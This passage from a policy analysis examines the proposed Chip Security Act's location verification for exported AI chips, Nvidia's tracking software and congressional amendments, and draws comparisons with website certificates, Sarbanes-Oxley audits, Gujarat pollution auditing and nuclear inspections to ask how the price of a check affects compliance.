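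Supporters answer that the bill rules out backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia's slogan against these features and replies that the bill's supporters don't want them either. The bill's text says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions.

A foreign customer could reasonably remain suspicious, because later laws may go further. Foster was already planning a bill in 2025 to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and now intends to introduce legislation in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This would be much closer to a kill switch, and it would probably use the same identification technology as pings.

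Six companies that specialise in tracking sensitive shipments take the opposite view to the SIA. They signed a letter saying that the Act would make American chipmakers more competitive, according to an NBC News report in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. These companies might win business from the Act. Neither side seems to have supported its prediction about sales with data on what customers do.

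### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Its use was optional, which is a serious limitation because smugglers would not use it.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, if they are outside the United States. It said customers could use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Nvidia said it would also continue visiting customers' sites.

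The timing suggests that Nvidia changed its policy because appearing careless about smuggling had become riskier. Huang had resigned earlier that month over a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of having connections to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated its chief executive 11 days after the resignation and made the announcement a week later, the day before House lawmakers questioned Huang for more than 11 hours. There is no sign that the software had become cheaper in those weeks.

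The new rule is still weaker than what the Act could require. Nvidia decides which customers the rule covers and what happens when a chip doesn't respond. Nvidia hasn't said that BIS can run the check without the customer's help, so the scheme may depend on the cooperation of the customer whose claim is being checked.

### The amendment that would study costs first

Congress has repeatedly softened the Act. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. The House draft of July 2025 changed this to a year and listed audits and company certifications alongside pings. Rehman notes that the version the committee approved in March 2026 also allows two years, rather than one, for studying stronger mechanisms. It says the Commerce Secretary "may" require those mechanisms, where the original bill said "shall". In the worst case, they might not arrive until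 four years after the Act becomes law.

Another version appeared in June 2026 as Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Representative Bill Huizenga had introduced the House bill, so this was the sponsor's own alternative and not an opponent's. It would have the Commerce Department study the mechanisms before requiring any of them:

- On the day the law takes effect, the department starts to assess possible mechanisms and what each might cost.
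- Within 210 days, it reports to Congress and recommends mechanisms that are effective, technically feasible and "cost-effective".
- Within 270 days, it proposes regulations.
- Within a year, it issues the final rule.

The final deadline is the same as in the March version, so on paper the study would not delay anything, but it could weaken the rule. The March text required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the amendment requires it only as far as the study recommends. The March text also made companies report failed checks, which the amendment leaves to the department's discretion.

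Huizenga's text addresses several of the industry's objections. It can't force companies to change their hardware, and it excludes chips inside the United States and products not meant for data centres. The department may apply different mechanisms to different regions and companies, so it could accept attestations from a large American cloud company and demand pings from an unknown reseller. It may also waive the requirements if they place an "undue burden" on American competitiveness, but it must send Congress a detailed quantitative justification 30 days beforehand.

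The study would fill the gap left by the Congressional Budget Office, since the government would have to analyse the cost of the mechanisms themselves. Later studies would also estimate the cost of defeating them at scale, which may be the more useful number. A $10 ping would be a poor defence for a $30,000 chip if it cost $50 to defeat, but it would remove the profit from smuggling if it cost $100,000 per chip to defeat.

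### Where the bill stands

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three sets of chip controls, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The two chambers have to agree on one text, and Rehman expected them to do so in December.

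Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026) reported in September that the two chipmakers were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions. Location checks may not have been their main concern, because the package also includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress more control over chip exports and could cost the companies far more in sales.

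Huang's resignation and return gave the measures new momentum. On 3 December, Scott signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support matters because his committee, Senate Banking, handles export controls. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%. The chance for the Chip Security Act alone could be lower. As of 5 December, the negotiators had not settled the question.

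### Cost, lost sales or politics

The cost of building the mechanisms is the least convincing explanation for the delay. Published estimates are tiny compared with the price of the chips, Alphabet reportedly tracks its own chips, and Nvidia has already put location software on more than 100,000 processors. The industry also kept opposing the bill after lawmakers added audits and attestations, which need no new technology. Some concern about cost was still reasonable, because exporters could not be sure that the Commerce Department would let them use the cheapest option. But if cost had been the main problem, the SIA could have strengthened its case by publishing an estimate.

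Lost sales explain the industry's opposition better. The $1 billion of smuggled chips is about 2% of Nvidia's $47 billion revenue in the quarter to July 2025. The likely loss is smaller still, because the $1 billion includes the smugglers' mark-up and Nvidia could sell many of the chips to other buyers while supplies are short. Losing the trust of legitimate foreign customers could cost much more. If tracking drove away customers who account for 5% of sales, Nvidia would lose more than $2 billion a quarter, which is hundreds of times the low estimate of the landmark servers' yearly cost. Nobody has shown that customers would leave on that scale, but a company could oppose the bill without thinking such a loss likely.

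Politics best explains the timing. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the government to explore location verification. The administration then relaxed some controls on chip sales to China, and the historian Chris Miller told Transformer that it had begun to prioritize American companies' market share. A government that wants to sell more chips abroad has less reason to spend money and risk goodwill to find smuggled ones. Support in Congress grew sharply in November 2026 because of a scandal, while the technology and its price stayed much the same.

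Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds should soon provide some evidence about lost sales. If those customers keep buying after Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory, the argument about trust will look weaker, though some may stay only because Huawei can't yet supply anything as good.

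## What happened when the price of checking changed in other industries

There are almost no cases in AI where the price of a check changed and little else did, but there are a few in older industries. The price of a website certificate fell from more than $100 a year to zero. American companies must buy an expensive audit once they pass a certain size, so researchers can study what companies do to avoid it. An experiment in India changed both how much pollution auditors earned and who paid them. Nuclear inspections are a useful contrast because governments have paid for them for decades despite the expense.

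### Free certificates for websites

When a browser opens an encrypted website, the site presents a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that the server's operator controls that web address. The site is the prover, and the browser checks the certificate automatically.

*Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, puts the average price of a certificate for one address at $178 a year among the five largest sellers in mid-2015. Installing a certificate often took more than an hour, and site owners had to repeat the job whenever it expired. Let's Encrypt, the non-profit authority that Aas and colleagues founded, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and software can request, install and renew them automatically. By January 2019, they covered 155 million addresses. Let's Encrypt spent about $3 million in 2018, or roughly two cents per address, though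 it also received donated services.

The encrypted share of page loads worldwide rose from 39% in late 2015 to more than 80% in 2019, according to ISRG (2019), the organisation that runs Let's Encrypt. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for Google's Chrome browser of 30–45% in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020.

Free certificates account directly for only a small part of this rise. In September 2019, they secured 3.7% of new encrypted connections in a test version of the Firefox browser. If the same was true of page loads, they supplied about 3 of the roughly 41 percentage points. Connections and page loads are different measures, but 3 is so far below 41 that the difference shouldn't matter much. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Savage and Voelker, 2018) found that a minority of popular sites accounted for most encrypted page views, and a popular site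 can easily afford $178.

Counting websites instead of page loads gives a very different result. Let's Encrypt had certified 58% of the working encrypted addresses that Aas and colleagues found in 2019. Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues (2016) found in *No domain left behind* that 98% of the certificates it issued in its first year went to sites outside the million most popular. Most of these sites were on shared hosting, the cheapest kind, where many sites use one server. The lower price therefore mattered mainly to small sites.

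Other incentives were changing at the same time. Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results in August 2014, over a year before certificates became free. In January 2017, Chrome started marking unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "not secure". It extended the warning to unencrypted sites in general in 2018, as Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April* recounts. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular throughout, which helps to separate these causes:

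| Date | Sites without encryption | Sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 62,142 | Not yet open |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 |

The number of unencrypted sites fell by 14% in the first 13 months of this period and by 38% in the next 11 months, after Chrome's first warnings. Certificates were free and the search reward was in place throughout, so the warnings are a better explanation for the faster decline.

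But warnings don't fully explain the growth of encryption either, since more than half of pages loaded on desktop Chrome were already encrypted by November 2016, according to Google's *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!* (2016). Warnings and cheaper certificates also depended on each other. Browser makers could hardly have put warnings on millions of small sites while a certificate cost $178, and Aas and colleagues say that widespread encryption made the warnings possible.

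Free options had also failed before. StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but the process wasn't fully automated and the company charged for cancelling certificates. DANE, a free alternative to ordinary certificates, came out in 2012. No major browser supported it, and neither site owners nor browser makers had a reason to adopt it first. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem by issuing ordinary certificates that nearly every browser already accepted.

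Many small sites adopted encryption because their hosting companies automated it. Three hosting companies that switched on encryption for their customers accounted for 47% of the sites in Aertsen and colleagues' data. Where people had to set it up themselves, free certificates often went unused. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt (2016)*, an early study from Carnegie Mellon University, found that only 54% of sites were using the certificates they had obtained.

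The sites that remain unencrypted allow a rough comparison between addresses for which certificates are easier and harder to get. Getting a certificate for a private address, such as the settings page of a home router, is still complicated because no one person owns the address. Thompson and colleagues report that 84% of page loads in Chrome on Linux were encrypted, rising to nearly 97% when they excluded private addresses. Private sites also benefit less from encryption, since an attacker has to be on the same network, so the difficulty of getting a certificate doesn't explain the whole difference.

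Free certificates for Content Credentials resemble DANE more than Let's Encrypt, because many platforms still don't show readers what the signatures contain. Let's Encrypt also kept the cost of its check low by confirming only who controls a web address, not whether the owner is honest. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites now use encryption. A free, automatic check on AI content would probably have the same limitation.

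### The audit that companies shrink to avoid

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404(a) requires the managers of a public company to assess its internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to examine those controls too. Companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million are exempt from the audit requirement in Section 404(b). Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have since exempted some larger companies, including many newly listed ones.

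Audits cost small companies the most relative to their revenue. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported in 2006 that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 for companies worth more than $1 billion. Those fees cover the whole audit, not only the work on controls. In 2025, GAO examined 96 companies that had recently lost the exemption. Radical Compliance's *A Question on SOX Compliance Costs* says the surge in their fees is well documented, but notes GAO's warning that the sample doesn't represent all companies.

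The exemption lets researchers look for a cost threshold. Suppose a company has a float of $77 million and expects the extra audit to cost $300,000 a year. It could drop below the $75 million cutoff by buying back $3 million of shares from outsiders, but it would have $3 million less to invest. If companies didn't mind the audit, about as many should have a float of $76 million as of $74 million. A cluster just below $75 million suggests that some are keeping their float low to avoid the audit.

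Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found such behaviour in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*. Compared with similar companies, those near the threshold invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, which both tend to lower a share price. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found that companies clustered below several regulatory thresholds. They estimated from the size of these clusters that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value.

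This is more direct evidence of a threshold than anything available for AI, because the companies gave up something valuable to avoid a check. But it doesn't show why they avoided the check. Some may have feared the result more than the fee, since an auditor who finds weak controls can alarm investors. Crossing $75 million also brings other duties, such as earlier reporting deadlines, and the 4.1% covers many rules besides Section 404(b).

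For companies above the size threshold, a lower audit cost reduced their bills but couldn't lead more of them to comply, since the law already required all of them to have the audit. In 2007, regulators replaced the original auditing standard with one that let auditors concentrate on the biggest risks. In 2011, SEC staff found that the cost of Section 404(b) had declined and advised against exempting medium-sized companies, because the benefits to investors outweighed the cost (Claims Journal, 2011).

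Critics say the audit still costs too much. The drug company Arcutis told a House hearing that it had spent $11 million on Section 404(b) since its founding in 2016, according to Thomson Reuters' *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens*. Allen (2025) testified that the audit may also reduce innovation at young companies, whatever their size. If so, an exemption based on size misses some of the companies the audit harms most.

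Employers can avoid New York's bias-audit law much more easily than companies can avoid Sarbanes-Oxley, because they only have to give a tool's score less weight. The closest AI equivalent to the $75 million float threshold may be the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, above which large models face extra duties. If many developers reported training runs just below that number, that would suggest they were avoiding the duties. But few developers train models near that size, and they report their own figures, whereas a company's float depends on a share price that anyone can look up.

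### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to hire an outside firm for a yearly audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors apparently sold favourable reports without taking all the measurements.

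The reported results support this suspicion. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while independent checks at the same factories found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, low enough for the factory to appear compliant but high enough to be believable.

Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the colleges' readings.

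Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limits. The 80% reduction mentioned earlier cut this share to about 5%. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary), mostly because the dirtiest factories polluted less. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limits. It rarely threatened to close a factory or ordered its power cut off for slightly exceeding a limit, but it usually did one or the other when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

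Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. It does suggest that a higher fee alone would have achieved little. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. Proper measurements also cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old one. An average auditor who cared only about immediate profit would therefore have taken the higher fee and still made up the measurements.

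The bonus for accuracy left the average fee at 45,000 rupees but paid the least accurate auditors 35,000 and the most accurate 52,500. Reported pollution jumped as soon as the bonus began, which suggests that auditors became more honest even though the average fee hadn't changed. The researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

The experiment also accidentally tested whether price affects participation. Factories under the new rules no longer paid for their audits, and about 70% of them submitted a report each year. Among the other factories, 74% did so in the first year and 64% in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. Making audits free didn't noticeably increase participation, perhaps because the greater risk of having a violation exposed offset the saving on the fee.

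Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that assign auditors at random. The rules don't yet settle who pays the auditors, because they leave fees to later guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and limited transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

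Bias audits are a good candidate for the same treatment because they involve many employers, several competing auditors and a standard calculation that a second auditor could repeat from the same data. But honest reports changed behaviour in Gujarat partly because the regulator acted on violations. It had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories in the year before the experiment. New York has hardly enforced its hiring law, so making audits more honest there might change employers' behaviour much less.

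### What states pay for nuclear inspections

Most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that promise by visiting nuclear sites, measuring material and comparing the measurements with the owners' records. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets aside €171.4 million for this work in 2026, or 39% of the agency's regular operating budget. That averages about €950,000 for each of its 180 member states, although rich countries pay far more than poor ones. The full cost of checking is higher, because the figure excludes voluntary contributions and whatever governments and nuclear companies spend on keeping records and receiving inspectors.

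States pay for inspections because an undetected bomb programme could be catastrophic, but they have kept funding tight. They froze the agency's 2026 budget at the previous year's level, without adjusting for inflation. In June, the EU (2026) expressed deep concern that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and said that more than half of the agency's members had not paid their contributions. Every country benefits from the inspections whether or not it pays, so each has some reason to let others pay.

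Money also doesn't guarantee access. In March 2026, the IAEA (2026) reported that it had not been able to see Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium for more than eight months. Iran had refused access to the sites attacked in June 2025, and a bigger budget would not have changed that. The agency had stopped all inspections on Iranian territory in February, according to its June 2026 statement (IAEA, 2026).

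The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people, but it has no verification regime. Governments spent years negotiating one, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. In the terms used for AI schemes, these objections concerned soundness and exposure rather than price.

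Nuclear material is easier to check than biological agents. Making a bomb requires uranium or plutonium that inspectors can weigh, and producing it usually takes large, specialised plants. A laboratory can grow a biological weapon from a tiny sample, using the same equipment it would use to make vaccines. The contrast suggests that states may pay for an expensive check when the stakes are high, but only if they believe it works and can accept what it reveals.

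Proposals for AI treaties involve both advanced chips and trained models. Chips resemble uranium because few companies can make them and inspectors can count them. A trained model is more like a pathogen, since someone can copy it onto a small drive and use it for harmless or harmful purposes. Inspectors are therefore more likely to succeed at counting a country's chips than at confirming that it has no copy of a forbidden model.

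### Which conditions carry over to AI

Let's Encrypt's success depended on verifiers who were already in place. Companies that buy computing from strangers, as Prime Intellect does, also already want to check the work and can reject it automatically, so a cheaper check should quickly lead to more checking. Content Credentials lack such verifiers on many platforms, but California's requirement to display provenance data could supply them from January 2027. If it does, free signing certificates may become much more useful than in 2026.

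The kind of automation used for website certificates also works for claims that a machine can check, such as whether a signature is valid or a chip answered a ping in time. It works poorly for outside evaluations of leading models, because evaluators need harder tests for each new generation of models, while a certificate confirms the same simple fact every year.

The shortage of qualified evaluators would make it difficult to assign them randomly to leading models, and it would also limit repeat checks like those in Gujarat. Each repeat check would require the developer to disclose its secrets again.

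The nuclear inspection system is the hardest to copy for AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to accept the full inspections it imposes on other members. An AI agreement that exempted the United States and China in the same way would leave out most of the computing it was meant to check. To cover that computing, the strongest states would have to open their data centres to their rivals, though they never had to open their weapons plants to get nuclear inspections started elsewhere.
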